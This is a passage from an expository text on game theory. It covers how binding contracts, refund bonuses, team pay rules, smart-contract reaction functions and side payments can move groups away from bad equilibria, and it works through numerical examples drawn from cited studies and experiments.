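A student who signs the contract loses nothing and may gain 0.60, so any chance that all the others will sign is reason enough to sign. Without the contract, a student choosing between 7 and 1 had to be 95 percent sure that each of the others would choose 7 before choosing 7 made sense.

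Nobody signing is still an equilibrium, because one signature changes nothing if two or more students refuse. It is a weak equilibrium, since students gain nothing by refusing. But if signing costs each student the equivalent of one cent, perhaps because they have to walk to an office, it is worthwhile only if the chance that all fourteen others sign is at least 1 in 60, which requires 75 percent confidence in each of them.

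The clause also stops a fisher on the lake from profiting by staying out. If two fishers keep to 2 units each whatever the third does, the third can earn 16 by refusing to sign, compared with 12 for signing. If the agreement instead lapses when he refuses, he earns 9. The clause works only if the other two would actually drop the agreement.

### Dikes and streetlights

Economists call a promise that binds only if enough others make it an assurance contract. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, describes a town that has to build a dike before a river floods. The payoffs to one resident are:

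| | Too few others help | Enough others help |
|---|---|---|
| You stay at home | 0 | 950 |
| You help | −100 | 900 |

Staying at home is better in both columns. In the first, helping is wasted effort, and in the second, the resident benefits from the dike without working on it. If the mayor announces that work will start only if enough people turn up, the −100 becomes 0, but a resident still gets 950 by staying at home and 900 by helping. If work starts only when everyone agrees to help, the 950 also becomes 0, and agreeing to help is worthwhile. But any outcome in which two or more people refuse is still an equilibrium, so a town of 25 has more than 33 million equilibria without a dike and one with it.

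In Bagnoli and Lipman's *Provision of Public Goods* (1989), people choose how much to give. Suppose a streetlight costs 1 and two neighbours each value it at 0.6. A collector buys the light if their contributions reach 1 and returns the money otherwise. Contributions that total exactly 1, with neither above 0.6, are an equilibrium, because giving less loses the light and giving more buys nothing extra. Both giving nothing is also an equilibrium, since neither neighbour would pay 1 alone.

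Bagnoli and Lipman argue that sensible neighbours won't get stuck there. Neither should offer more than 0.6, which is all the light is worth to each of them. That means an offer below 0.4 can never buy the light, so neither should offer that little when a higher offer might buy it and the collector refunds the money if it doesn't. But if both offer more than 0.4 and the total still falls short, either can cover the rest of the cost while paying less than 0.6 in total. If both have offered 0.45, for example, either one gains by raising the offer to 0.55. They prove for any number of people that if the light is worth more than it costs, the equilibria that survive this kind of reasoning are exactly those in which the group buys it and nobody pays more than it is worth to them.

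This result assumes that everyone knows how much the light is worth to everyone else. Someone who doesn't know may offer less and hope that the others make up the difference.

It also depends on the light being all or nothing. Suppose each of two neighbours values a first light at 1 and a second at 0.7, and that one light costs 1 and two cost 2.3. They should buy both, since the second adds 1.4 in total value and costs 1.3. But if they give 2.3 in total, at least one of them gives 1.15 or more. That neighbour can give 1 less and lose only the second light, which is worth 0.7 to them. Bagnoli and Lipman solve this by collecting for one light at a time, so that even a small cut in anyone's contribution always loses the group a whole light.

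Experiments support the idea that refunds increase giving. In *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, Cadsby and Maynes (1999) found that a money-back guarantee made laboratory groups more likely to pay for a shared good. List's *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* describes a field experiment in which a university asked 3,000 households to contribute to a campaign. Contributions rose when the university promised a refund. They also rose when it announced that it already had more of the money, increasing almost sixfold as this share went from 10 to 67 percent of the target.

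### Paying people when the agreement fails

Tabarrok's proposal addresses the equilibrium where nobody signs. An entrepreneur offers each person a contract to help pay for a shared good. If too few people accept, the entrepreneur pays a small sum to everyone who did. If enough accept, they each pay the entrepreneur, who provides the good.

If the contract needs everyone, accepting is the best choice whatever the others do. A person who accepts gets the small payment if somebody else refuses, and otherwise gets the good for less than it is worth to them, while a person who refuses gets nothing. The fifteen students could escape their bad equilibrium in the same way. If someone promised two cents to each signer of a failed contract, signing would be better than refusing even if it cost a cent and everyone else refused. All fifteen would then sign, so nobody would have to pay the two cents.

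The entrepreneur can charge each person almost as much as the good is worth to them, and so makes a profit on any good worth more than it costs. Tabarrok expects competition between entrepreneurs to push the price down to cost.

The contract works less well if people's valuations are private. Suppose a good costs nothing to provide, and each person's valuation is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Tabarrok shows that a profit-maximizing entrepreneur offers terms that only people with valuations above one half will accept, and requires about half the group to accept. The contract then fails half the time, although the group would always be better off with the good. When it fails, the entrepreneur must pay everyone who accepted.

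Cason and Zubrickas (*Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, 2017) ran the first experiment on a version in which the payment, called a refund bonus, is proportional to what a person offered to give. In theory, if total bonuses don't exceed the good's net value, the group always provides the good and nobody receives a bonus.

In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) tested bonuses with students in groups of ten. Each group had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each member privately learned what the project was worth to them, between 20 and 100, and could see the running total.

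| If the group misses the target | Projects funded | Average shortfall of failed projects |
|---|---|---|
| Refund only | 43.5% | 86 |
| Refund and a 20% bonus | 60.5% | 29 |
| Refund and a 20% bonus on money offered in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 |

Every project was worth at least 469 to its group, so the groups should have funded them all. Without bonuses, many projects fell far short of their funding, which suggests that those groups were near the equilibrium where nobody gives. With bonuses on all contributions, the projects that failed usually fell short by less, and many failed because students waited until the last seconds to see whether others would pay.

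In the blog post *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Tabarrok presents refund bonuses as a challenge to Paul Samuelson's 1954 conclusion that no decentralized pricing system can provide the best amount of public goods. The experiment supports a weaker claim, since a third of the projects failed even under the best of the three rules. In real campaigns, somebody would have to risk the money for the bonuses, although Cason and colleagues calculate that the extra successes can cover the cost.

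### When only the total can be verified

A court can easily check whether a neighbour paid 0.5 towards a streetlight, but effort is often harder to verify. Ada may know that Ben was careless but be unable to prove it. In that case, a contract between them can refer only to what they produced together.

Bengt Holmström studied this problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Suppose Ada and Ben do a job in which their output is e₁ + e₂, measured in money, and an effort of e costs the person who makes it e²/2. An extra unit of effort produces 1 and costs e, so the efficient effort is 1 each. They then produce 2, and if they split it equally, each is left with 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. But if they choose their efforts separately, each gets only half of what an extra unit produces, so each stops at 0.5 and is left with 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375. Unequal shares don't help. If Ada gets 80 percent, she puts in 0.8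 and Ben 0.2, and together they are left with 0.66, compared with 0.75 under equal shares.

Holmström proved that no rule that always divides the whole output among the members can produce efficient effort, even if it includes fines and sudden jumps in pay. Border's lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), give the full proof, which is short in the case of Ada and Ben. Suppose each is supposed to put in 1, and output falls short by a small amount ε. Either of them could be responsible, so the rule has to deter both. The one who cut back saved ε − ε²/2 in effort, so each person's pay must fall by at least that much, and their total pay by at least 2ε − ε². But a rule that always pays out the whole output can reduce total pay only by the lost output, ε, which is too little for any ε below 1. In a team of ten, total pay would have to fall by about ten times the lost output.

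A rule that sometimes destroys output can do better. Suppose Ada and Ben get 1 each if output reaches 2, and otherwise destroy all of it. If Ben puts in 1, Ada gets 0.5 by doing the same. If she puts in any less, she loses all her pay, so her best alternative is to do nothing and get 0. Both putting in 1 is therefore an equilibrium.

But both doing nothing is now an equilibrium too. If Ben does nothing, Ada would have to put in 2, at a cost of 2, to earn 1. The rule has turned a free-rider problem into a stag hunt. If Ada is choosing between putting in 1 and putting in nothing, she should work if she thinks Ben is at least 50 percent likely to put in 1. But equal sharing gives her 0.375 without any doubt about Ben, so if she expects to put in 1 under the new rule, she should prefer it to equal sharing only if she is at least 87.5 percent sure that Ben will put in 1 too.

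The threat to destroy output is also hard to believe. If Ada and Ben have produced 1.9, they would both rather share it than destroy it. Rasmusen notes that this is one reason for a team to have an outsider, such as an owner, who keeps the output if the team misses the target. But the outsider then benefits if the team narrowly misses, and could bribe Ada to do slightly less by offering her more than the 1 she would lose.

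Rasmusen adds that free-riding returns if output depends partly on luck, because a little less effort then only slightly lowers the chance of reaching the target. In the example, whether it returns depends on how much luck matters. If luck adds or subtracts up to 1, with every amount equally likely, and both are putting in 1, Ada gains by cutting back slightly, because she loses only half as much in expected pay as she saves in effort. If luck adds or subtracts at most 0.25, they can lower the target to 1.75, and putting in 1 each is still an equilibrium, provided the outsider makes up the pay whenever output is below 2.

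Holmström's result also has limits. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, if an outsider can verify enough separate features of the output, there is almost always a rule that pays out the whole output and produces efficient effort. If each member chooses one kind of effort, two features are enough for a team of three or more, while a pair needs three. The proof about Ada and Ben also assumes that they care only about their average pay. Rasmusen's *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (1987) shows that if members dislike risk, a team may get efficient effort with what he calls a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when output is low. All the money stays in the team, but the risk of being punished can deter members from slacking.

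### Committing to a rule instead of an effort

Players can also commit in advance to how they will respond to each other. In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026) have each player commit to a reaction function, a rule that fixes the player's own action for every combination of the others' actions. They suggest doing this with smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that nobody can change once they are running. Each player would submit a rule and a deposit that covers the most they might have to invest. The program would then find a set of actions consistent with all the rules, make the investments and return the unused part of the deposits.

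A set of actions consistent with all the rules is called a fixed point. Suppose all fifteen students commit to matching the lowest effort among the others. Everyone choosing 7 is a fixed point, because each student's rule then requires 7. The same is true of every lower effort level down to 1, so the rules allow the same seven outcomes as the original game.

Gudmundsson and Hougaard get from there to 7 by assuming that players judge any set of rules by the fixed point they like best. They also count a set of rules as an equilibrium only if one fixed point is at least as good as all the others for everyone. In the minimum-effort game, a program could make the assumption true by starting everyone at 7 and applying the rules, which would leave everyone at 7. If it started everyone at 1, they would stay at 1. The students would have to know that the program starts everyone at 7, but none of them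 would have a reason to object.

The rule of matching the lowest effort is also safe. If one student insists on 4, a program that starts at 7 brings all the others down to 4, where everyone earns 1.00, so nobody is left at 7 earning less. Gudmundsson and Hougaard prove that this is the only rule with two further properties. First, if all the other players share some rule, a player who matches the lowest effort does at least as well as by adopting theirs. Second, the player responds the same way to any two situations that offer the same payoffs.

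They also prove that no other rule can do better against players who never respond to higher efforts by lowering their own, but only if the gains from coordinating are small compared with the cost of effort. With seven effort levels, a must be less than 1.2 times b, but in the Texas experiment it was twice b. When the gains are that large, another rule can do better. Suppose your partner always chooses one unit less than you, down to a minimum of 1. With the Texas payoffs, if you match this partner, you both end up at 1 and you earn 0.70. If you always choose 7, your partner chooses 6 and you earn 1.10.

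Rules of this kind can also support outcomes that are not equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, if each player commits to cooperating exactly when the other does, both cooperate, and neither gains by switching to another rule. On the lake, each fisher could commit to 3 units if the other puts in 3, and to 4 otherwise. When several people share the cost of something that benefits all of them, Gudmundsson and Hougaard recommend that each match the average of the others' contributions, rounded down to a whole number. If they rounded up, anyone could give one unit less without the others cutting back.

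With four or more players, however, suitable rules can support every outcome, including the worst. The proof relies on contrived rules: if any single player changes course, the group has no fixed point, which the model treats as worse than any other result. In program equilibrium, a related idea from computer science, players submit programs that can read each other's code. In the simplest version, two programs cooperate only if they are identical, so even a trivial difference prevents cooperation.

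Gudmundsson and Hougaard conclude that such commitments could in principle let a large group of strangers coordinate on the first attempt. Their evidence consists of proofs and a simulation, so they haven't shown that people would submit the right rules. The method also suits money better than work, because a program can hold a deposit but can't measure how carefully Ben checked his half of the report.

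### Efficient for whom?

An agreement on the contract surface is efficient for the people who choose the efforts, but it may hurt others. For example, buyers lose when Cournot's two producers agree to sell less. The buyers' gain is what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay, which equals S²/2.

| | Total output | Price | Producers' profit | Buyers' gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
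| Producers compete | 8 | 4 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| Producers make a binding agreement | 6 | 6 | 36 | 18 | 54 |
| Best for producers and buyers together | 12 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 72 |

A cartel agreement brings producers to a point where none can gain more without another losing, but it leaves producers and buyers together further from the highest total gain. Deposits, clauses that require every signature and matching rules work as well for a cartel as for two fishers. Courts in most countries refuse to enforce cartel agreements, but a program that already holds the producers' deposits would not need a court.

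Restraint on a real lake may also benefit buyers. The World Bank estimates that less fishing would eventually increase the catch, which implies that buyers would have more fish to buy once stocks recovered. The payoffs of the people who sign an agreement therefore don't show whether outsiders gain or lose.

The outsider can also be an employer. *The Optimality of Team Contracts* (Barlo and Özdoğan, 2013) describes two managers who can verify each other's effort, although the firm's owner can't, and who can make enforceable contracts with each other. In one example, the first manager's effort raises average profit and the second's only makes profit less variable. The owner, who doesn't mind risk, offers pay that leaves the second manager idle. The first manager dislikes risk and has pay that depends on profit, so they pay the second to work. Both managers gain and the owner loses nothing,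 but in other cases such private agreements leave the owner worse off. If more effort by either manager always raises average profit and reduces risk, and the owner wants as much effort as possible from both, the owner does best to pay them as a team and let them agree between themselves on the work.

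## Side payments: when paying each other works and when it backfires

Players can also make contracts about money alone. Alfredo can promise Bob a payment that depends on how much each of them fishes, instead of binding himself to 3 units of effort. A court then has to enforce only the payment.

### The rancher and the farmer

Ronald Coase made the best-known argument for such payments in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). In his example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbour's farm. One steer destroys crops worth $1 a year, a second another $2, a third $3 and a fourth $4. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, keeping a third steer costs him $3. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 a year to give up the third steer, and he forgoes that money if he keeps it. A third steer costs him $3 either way, so he keeps the same number of cattle, and the law decides only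 who pays whom. The argument assumes that bargaining is free, and Coase stressed that it usually isn't.

On the lake, the right payments lead to the joint optimum. Suppose each fisher must pay the other 3 for every unit of his own effort. A unit then earns Alfredo 9 − S instead of 12 − S, where S is total effort, and his best response to Bob's effort eⱼ becomes (9 − eⱼ)/2. In the only equilibrium, each fisher puts in 3 units. The payments cancel out, and each earns 18 instead of 16.

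Each side would like a rate that favours it, and Hal Varian proposed a way round this in 1994. In Coase's example, the farmer would name the price that the rancher pays per steer, the rancher would name the price that the farmer receives, and the rancher would pay a penalty if the two differed. The farmer can't raise the price he receives, so he uses the price he names only to get the herd size he wants. He wants the herd to grow until the last steer does as much harm as he is paid for it. The rancher names the same price as the farmer to avoid the penalty. The price therefore equals the harm done by the last steer, and the rancher takes that harm fully into account.

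Joel Guttman had suggested a simpler scheme for shared goods in 1978, in which people promise to match each other's contributions. Suppose every dollar spent on a shared garden is worth 60 cents to each of two neighbours. Neither will give a dollar to get back 60 cents. But if each has promised to match the other, a dollar from one puts two dollars into the garden, and the person who gave the first dollar gets back $1.20.

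Both schemes restrict the kinds of payment that players can promise. The fishers' rate of 3 per unit does too, because Alfredo can decide only how much to fish. If he could also choose what to promise, he might prefer a different payment.

### When players can promise anything

In Jackson and Wilkie's *Endogenous games and mechanisms* (2005), players can make any binding promises to pay one another, and each payment can depend on what everyone does. They make their promises simultaneously, see them all, and then play the game. Even though writing contracts is free and everyone knows all the payoffs, the outcome is not always efficient.

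A prisoner's dilemma shows how this can happen.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ada cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| Ada defects | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose each player promises to pay 2 to the other for cooperating. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each still gets 2. A lone defector now gets 4 − 2 = 2, so neither gains by defecting.

But Ada can do better by promising instead to hand back Ben's 2 whenever she receives it, and to pay him slightly more than 1 if he cooperates while she defects. Defecting is now best for her whatever Ben does. Ben can see this, so he cooperates, which gives him slightly more than the 0 he would get by defecting too. Ada ends up with almost 3 rather than 2, and Ben with almost nothing.

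Whatever Ben promises, Ada can hand his money back and add her own promise, so she can always get almost 3. Jackson and Wilkie call 3 her solo payoff, the most she can guarantee herself through her own promises when the other player promises nothing. A pair of promises can't last if it gives either player less than their solo payoff. Ben's solo payoff is also 3, but their payoffs never total more than 4, so whatever they promise each other, at least one of them would do better with a different promise.

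Cooperation becomes possible if a lone defector gets 3 instead of 4. Ada can then get only 3 − 1 = 2 by defecting and paying Ben to cooperate, no more than she gets from mutual cooperation. If each promises the other 1 for cooperating, neither gains by changing the promise. The same promises get both authors to work in the version of the report game where slacking is dominant, and again neither gains by changing them.

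In a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, mutual payments can support cooperation if a player gains no more by defecting against a cooperator than by defecting against a defector. In the table, a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector, so the payments fail. If the 4 were a 3, both gains would be 1 and the payments could work.

A promise to pay can also make a group worse off even if the payment is never made. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, describe two drivers heading towards each other. If the first swerves and the second goes straight, they get 1 and 2, which is the best total. If the first goes straight and the second swerves, they get 2 and 0. If both swerve they get nothing, and if both go straight they lose 10 each. Suppose the first driver promises to pay the second 20 if the first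 swerves and the second goes straight. The first driver is now better off going straight whatever the second does, so the second does best by swerving. The first driver gets 2 instead of 1, the second gets 0 instead of 2, and the total falls from 3 to 2.

### Two states and two fishers

In the escalation game, the same power to make promises gets rid of the bad equilibrium. Suppose state A promises B slightly more than 2 if B restrains while A escalates. B's payoffs are now:

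| | B restrains | B escalates |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4 | 3 |
| A escalates | slightly over 2 | 2 |

Restraint is now best for B whatever A does. A knows this and also restrains, because it gets 4 by restraining and less than 1 by escalating. Mutual restraint is the only equilibrium left, and A never has to pay.

The promise also resolves Aumann's objection to cheap talk. If state A planned to escalate, it would now get 2 if B escalated and less than 1 if B restrained, so it would no longer have a reason to lie about its plans.

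Each state's solo payoff is 4, since no outcome gives a state more. For two players, Jackson and Wilkie prove that an equilibrium of the original game can still be the outcome if and only if it gives both players at least their solo payoffs. Mutual restraint meets this condition, but mutual escalation, which gives each state 2, does not. In practice, a state that had just gained the upper hand would have to pay compensation, and few courts could force it to, but it could deposit the money with a third country in advance.

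On the lake, free promises make things worse. Suppose Alfredo promises Bob 100 if he himself puts in anything other than 7.2 units, which commits him to 7.2. If Bob fishes too, his best response is 2.4 units, which would earn him 2.4 × 2.4 = 5.76. So Alfredo also promises him slightly more than 5.76 for staying ashore, and Bob stays ashore. Alfredo is left with

7.2 × (12 − 7.2) − 5.76 = 28.8.

The efficient effort for a single boat is 6, but Alfredo would earn less by committing to 6 than by overfishing. Bob could then earn 9 by fishing, and paying him 9 not to fish would reduce Alfredo's 36 to 27. Alfredo overfishes to make fishing less profitable for Bob, so that Bob will accept a smaller payment.

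Bob can make the same promises, so each fisher's solo payoff is at least 28.8. Together they would need at least 57.6, but the lake yields at most 36. The agreement to pay 3 per unit therefore fails, and so does the joint optimum of 18 each that it supported. The original equilibrium of 16 each fails too. Whatever the two fishers promise each other, at least one of them would rather promise something else, and the theorem doesn't determine where they end up.

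Small changes in timing can matter a good deal. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that when two players take turns making binding offers, the outcome is more efficient, in a certain sense, than when they make their offers simultaneously. Geffner and colleagues say that another variant, in which players choose their promises and actions at the same time, has substantially different equilibria.

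### Three or more players

Alfredo could protect his plan from Bob's promises because he could always hand Bob's money back. With three players, some of the money goes to somebody else.

Suppose Carla joins Ada and Ben in the report game on the same terms. The game still has one equilibrium where everyone works one week and gets 1, and another where everyone works two weeks and gets 2. With only two authors, Ada could remove the worse equilibrium by promising to pay Ben slightly more than 1 if he works two weeks while she works one.

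Now suppose each of the three has promised that if they work two weeks, they will pay 10 to each of the others. These promises are strange, but nobody gains by withdrawing only their own. If Ada withdraws hers and tries to get Ben to work two weeks, she has to compensate him for the 20 he would owe, and she gets only 10 of that back because the other 10 goes to Carla. She would lose far more than the 1 point she could gain from a better report, so all three keep working one week.

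Jackson and Wilkie prove that with three or more players, every original equilibrium in which nobody randomizes survives in this way. They also prove that promises can support any outcome, with any division of its total payoff that gives everyone at least what they get in one of those equilibria. Three fishers who earn 9 each in equilibrium can therefore reach 12 each. Their promises can make it stable for everyone to put in 2 units and also for everyone to put in 3. The fishers then put in 2 each if everyone has made the agreed promises and 3 each if anyone hasn't. Payments to third parties again make it too expensive for one fisher to bribe the others to abandon the plan.

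Two fishers who can promise each other any payment can't sustain the joint optimum, but three can. The three can also stay at 3 units each, just as the three authors can stay at one week. In groups of three, side payments make it possible to escape a bad equilibrium but don't guarantee it. These results assume that everyone knows everyone's payoffs and that nobody can stay out of the contracting stage. Tore Ellingsen and Elena Paltseva later questioned the second assumption.

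### Promises in small steps

Geffner and colleagues trace the trouble to the size of the promises, since one large promise can change the whole game before the other player can react. They show the danger with this game:

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1: B | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

The only equilibrium is for both to choose A. Both choosing B gives the highest total, 7, and if player 1 paid player 2 between 3 and 10, both would be better off than at A. But player 1 can get both to choose B by paying less. Player 1 can promise player 2 slightly more than 1 if both choose B, and slightly more than 2 if only player 2 does. Player 2 is then better off choosing B whatever player 1 does. If player 2 has promised nothing, player 1 gets almost 9 and player 2 about −2, less than the 0 player 2 would get without any promises.

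If the players could vote afterwards on whether to keep all the promises or cancel them, player 2 would refuse this deal. Geffner and colleagues show that such a vote would solve the problem, but they consider it unrealistic because it lets players cancel contracts that are supposed to be binding. They replace it with a sequence of small promises. In each round, each player can promise to pay others or to destroy some of their own money, up to a fixed amount for each outcome. Another round follows only if everyone votes for it. Otherwise they play the game with the promises made so far.

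Suppose the cap is 1. Player 1 adds 1 to the payment for both choosing B in each of six rounds, so the payoffs there change as follows:

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | −3 |
| 1 | 9 | −2 |
| 2 | 8 | −1 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |

They then stop and both choose B. If anyone departs from the plan, the others immediately stop making promises and everyone chooses A. This threat works because a player who is the only one to leave A loses 2, and no single round of promises can make up for that. Anyone who departs from the plan therefore gets 0 instead of 4 or 3.

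The main theorem of Geffner and colleagues covers any game with a finite number of choices. If the cap is small enough, staged promises can support any division of the highest possible total payoff that makes everyone strictly better off than in the starting equilibrium. That equilibrium must be non-degenerate, which roughly means that a tiny change in payoffs can't destroy it.

This is enough to get Alfredo and Bob to a better outcome. Suppose they can put in only whole units of effort. In equilibrium they put in 4 each, and a fisher who alone moves to 3 or 5 loses 1. If they agree on 3 each, a fisher who cheats does best by putting in 4 or 5, which earns him 20 instead of 18. With a cap of 0.5, each fisher can promise in every round to destroy another 0.5 of his own money if he puts in 4 or 5 while the other puts in 3. After four rounds cheating earns only 20 − 2 = 18, so neither has a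 reason to cheat and no money is destroyed. If a fisher tries something else during these rounds, such as Alfredo's plan to earn 28.8, he can change any payoff by only 0.5 before the other stops the process and they go back to 4 each.

Equilibria that depend on ties can break down. In another example from Geffner and colleagues, an equilibrium gives both players 5, but each player has another choice that is exactly as good. With a single promise of a tiny payment, the first player can upset this equilibrium and reach an outcome that gives that player 9 and the other 2. The method can't protect the second player, because the threat of returning to the original equilibrium is gone.

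The threat shares another weakness with the traders' two-round plan. Suppose player 1 stops after the fourth round, when both choosing B pays 6 and 1. By then, both choosing B is an equilibrium, and both players prefer it to the 0 they get from choosing A. If they can talk, they will probably choose B, and player 1 will have gained 2 by stopping early. The plan works only if player 2 would rather punish than take the 1.

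The theorem also shows only that staged promises can reach a good outcome, and Geffner and colleagues note that players may not reach it. Players may disagree about which division to aim for, and the promises may create new inefficient equilibria. Geffner and colleagues answer that a default such as equal division can settle the disagreement, and that players whose incentives agree tend to avoid bad outcomes. The Texas students' results are a reason to doubt the second answer, because the large groups ended up near the bottom even though all the students preferred the top equilibrium.

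### Paying so that only the good equilibrium is left

Someone who wants to be certain of the good outcome can pay enough to rule out all the others. Suppose an outsider offers fourteen of the fifteen students in the minimum-effort game slightly more than 0.60 each for choosing 7. A student who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 earns 0.60 less than by choosing 1, so the payment makes 7 the best choice for all fourteen whatever the others do. The fifteenth student can see this and chooses 7 without a payment. The outsider pays about 8.40 in total, and the students together earn 9.00 more from the game than if they all chose 1.

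Economists call this divide and conquer. The payer makes sure some people take part and relies on them to bring in the rest. This treats identical people unequally, since fourteen students end up with about 1.90 each and the last with 1.30. If the outsider had to offer everyone the same amount, the payments would total 9.00 and use up the whole gain.

Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, studied what happens when a payer makes a separate contract with each person but can't choose which equilibrium they will play, or can't offer them different terms. The outcome depends on whether people become more or less eager to take part as others join. If they become more eager, the payer faces several equilibria and has to spend money to get rid of the bad ones.

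The inequality can be much larger when the payer can't see who did what. *Incentives and Discrimination*, lecture slides by Winter (2024) on a result he published in 2004, describes a project made up of several tasks, each done by a different person. A task is certain to succeed if that person makes an effort, which costs them c, and succeeds with probability α if they don't. The project succeeds only if every task does, and an employer can pay people only when the project succeeds.

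Suppose there are three people, effort costs 1 and α is one half. If two of them make an effort, the third raises the chance of success from a half to 1 by making an effort too. A reward of 2 each for success is enough to cover the cost, so everyone making an effort is an equilibrium. But nobody making an effort is also an equilibrium, because when the other two are idle, one person's effort raises the chance of success only from an eighth to a quarter. That increase is worth 2 × 1/8 = 0.25 to the person, less than the cost of 1.

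The employer can remove the bad equilibrium by paying one person enough to make effort worthwhile even if they expect nobody else to make any. The second person needs only enough to make effort worthwhile once they know the first will make an effort, and the third only enough to make it worthwhile once they know both of the others will.

| | Others certain to make an effort | Increase in the chance of success | Reward needed |
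|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 1/8 to 1/4 | 8 |
| Second person | 1 | 1/4 to 1/2 | 4 |
| Third person | 2 | 1/2 to 1 | 2 |

The total is 14, plus a tiny amount to break the ties. Equal rewards would have to be 8 each, or 24 in total. Rewards of 2 each cost only 6, but then the group might end up with nobody working. The employer pays 8 more to avoid that risk, and 6 of it goes to the first person.

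Winter proves that the cheapest schemes that guarantee effort all give these people unequal rewards. More generally, such schemes all give everyone a different reward if and only if each person's effort adds more to the chance of success when more of the others make an effort. Tiny differences between people can therefore determine who gets a much larger reward. If the three people's costs are 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002, the cheapest scheme pays them 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004 respectively, so the person with the lowest cost gets the most.

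The employer pays the extra money because people are unsure what the others will do, and can save most of it by reducing that doubt. If the three can meet and agree to work together, rewards of 2 each are enough, because an agreement to be idle would leave all of them worse off. Winter also finds that having people work in sequence costs less. If each sees what the earlier ones did, the last will work for 2, but only if both of the others have. The second will work for 4/3, knowing that the last person would be idle if the second were. By the same reasoning, the first will work for 8/7. The total is about 4.5, less than a third of 14.

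The employer would also save money by paying people for their own effort, if a court could verify it. The employer could then promise to compensate anyone who makes an effort when the others don't. If that promise persuades everyone to make an effort, it costs nothing, like Tabarrok's refund bonus or state A's promise to B. Winter's employer can pay only when the project succeeds, so the employer has to pay out on every promise that persuades someone.

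The method can fail when offers are secret, because the fifteenth student chooses 7 without payment only if she knows about the other fourteen offers. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide-and-conquer offers can arise when everyone sees them, but not when offers are private and people who receive an unexpected offer don't change their beliefs about what others received.

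A payer may also be unable to contract with everyone whose actions affect the outcome. Li (2025), in *Contracting against Non-contractible Outsider*, gives the example of a government that can subsidize a domestic firm but can't contract with its foreign competitor. Each firm wants to produce less when the other produces more. This can create several equilibria when the government contracts with only one firm, but would not if it could contract with both.

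Chan, in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, extends the divide-and-conquer method to a large class of games with a weighted form of the potential function, and shows that the payer should rank people by their weights and begin with the lowest. Hatakeyama (2025), in *Incentives and discrimination*, finds that Winter's unequal rewards disappear if the firm can also choose how people's efforts combine into output.

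### Paying a rival not to fight

Experiments suggest that people use side payments, but not in the way the theory predicts. In Kimbrough and Sheremeta's *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict* (2013), pairs of students competed for a prize worth 60. As with the two colleagues who compete for a promotion, each student's chance of winning equaled their share of the total spending, and neither got their spending back. In equilibrium, each spends 15 and is left with 15 on average, so the pair wastes half the prize.

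In some sessions, one student, the proposer, could offer the other money to give up their claim. If the offer was binding, a student who accepted it could not compete. The proposer should offer 15, which is what the other student can expect from a fight, and keep 45. If the offer was not binding, the other student could take the money and fight anyway, so the proposer should offer nothing. The experiment used 104 students, who each played 30 rounds with a new random partner every time.

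| | No offers possible | Non-binding offers | Binding offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average offer | – | 11.0 | 26.2 |
| Pairs that avoided a fight | 0% | 14.4% | 67.5% |
| Average spending by pairs that fought | 58.6 | 48.0 | 53.1 |
| Left for the pair, out of 60 | 1.4 | 18.7 | 42.8 |
| Predicted | 30 | 30 | 60 |

Without offers, pairs spent almost the whole prize fighting over it. Binding offers recovered most of the loss, and 87 percent of the improvement came from avoiding fights. Proposers offered far more than they needed to, but the other students still rejected almost a third of the offers. The rejected offers averaged 23.3, while a student who fought in this version of the game could expect to end up with only about 3.5.

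Kimbrough and Sheremeta suggest that people may reject an offer because it seems unfair, as they do in experiments where one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can only accept or refuse. Another possible reason is that they enjoy winning for its own sake. Students who made low offers as proposers also rejected more offers when the roles changed, so some of them may have preferred to fight.

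Proposers offered something 68.5 percent of the time, even though non-binding offers should have made no difference. Few of those offers prevented a fight, and 61 percent of the gain came from lower spending in the fights that still happened. When a student accepted an offer and fought anyway, the two spent 24.9 and 22.9 on average, compared with 26.8 and 28.6 after a student rejected one. The offers may have worked as a sign of goodwill, although Kimbrough and Sheremeta could not rule out other explanations. Proposers ended with 4.7 on average and the others with 14.0, so most of the benefit went to those who received the money.

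Only one student in each pair could make an offer, so the students could not outdo each other's promises as Alfredo and Bob would. Pairs in which both players could make offers have also done well in at least some laboratory games. Kimbrough and Sheremeta cite an experiment by Charness, Fréchette and Qin in which people used side payments to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

Companies sometimes pay rivals not to compete. In the United States, the first company to apply to sell a generic version of a drug can get 180 days as the only generic seller, so the patent holder has a reason to pay it to wait. Both companies gain by sharing the profits of a longer monopoly. The US Federal Trade Commission estimated in 2009 that such deals delayed generic drugs by an average of 17 months and cost consumers about $3.5 billion a year.

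## Why some players stay out of an agreement

An agreement to fish less leaves more fish for everyone, including fishers who didn't sign it. The theory of side payments mostly assumes that all players take part in the bargaining. If players can stay out, they can free-ride on the agreement.

### When only some players agree

Suppose Alfredo and Bob share the lake with a third fisher, Diego. As before, each chooses 3 units and earns 9 without an agreement, and each earns 12 if all three agree on 2 units.

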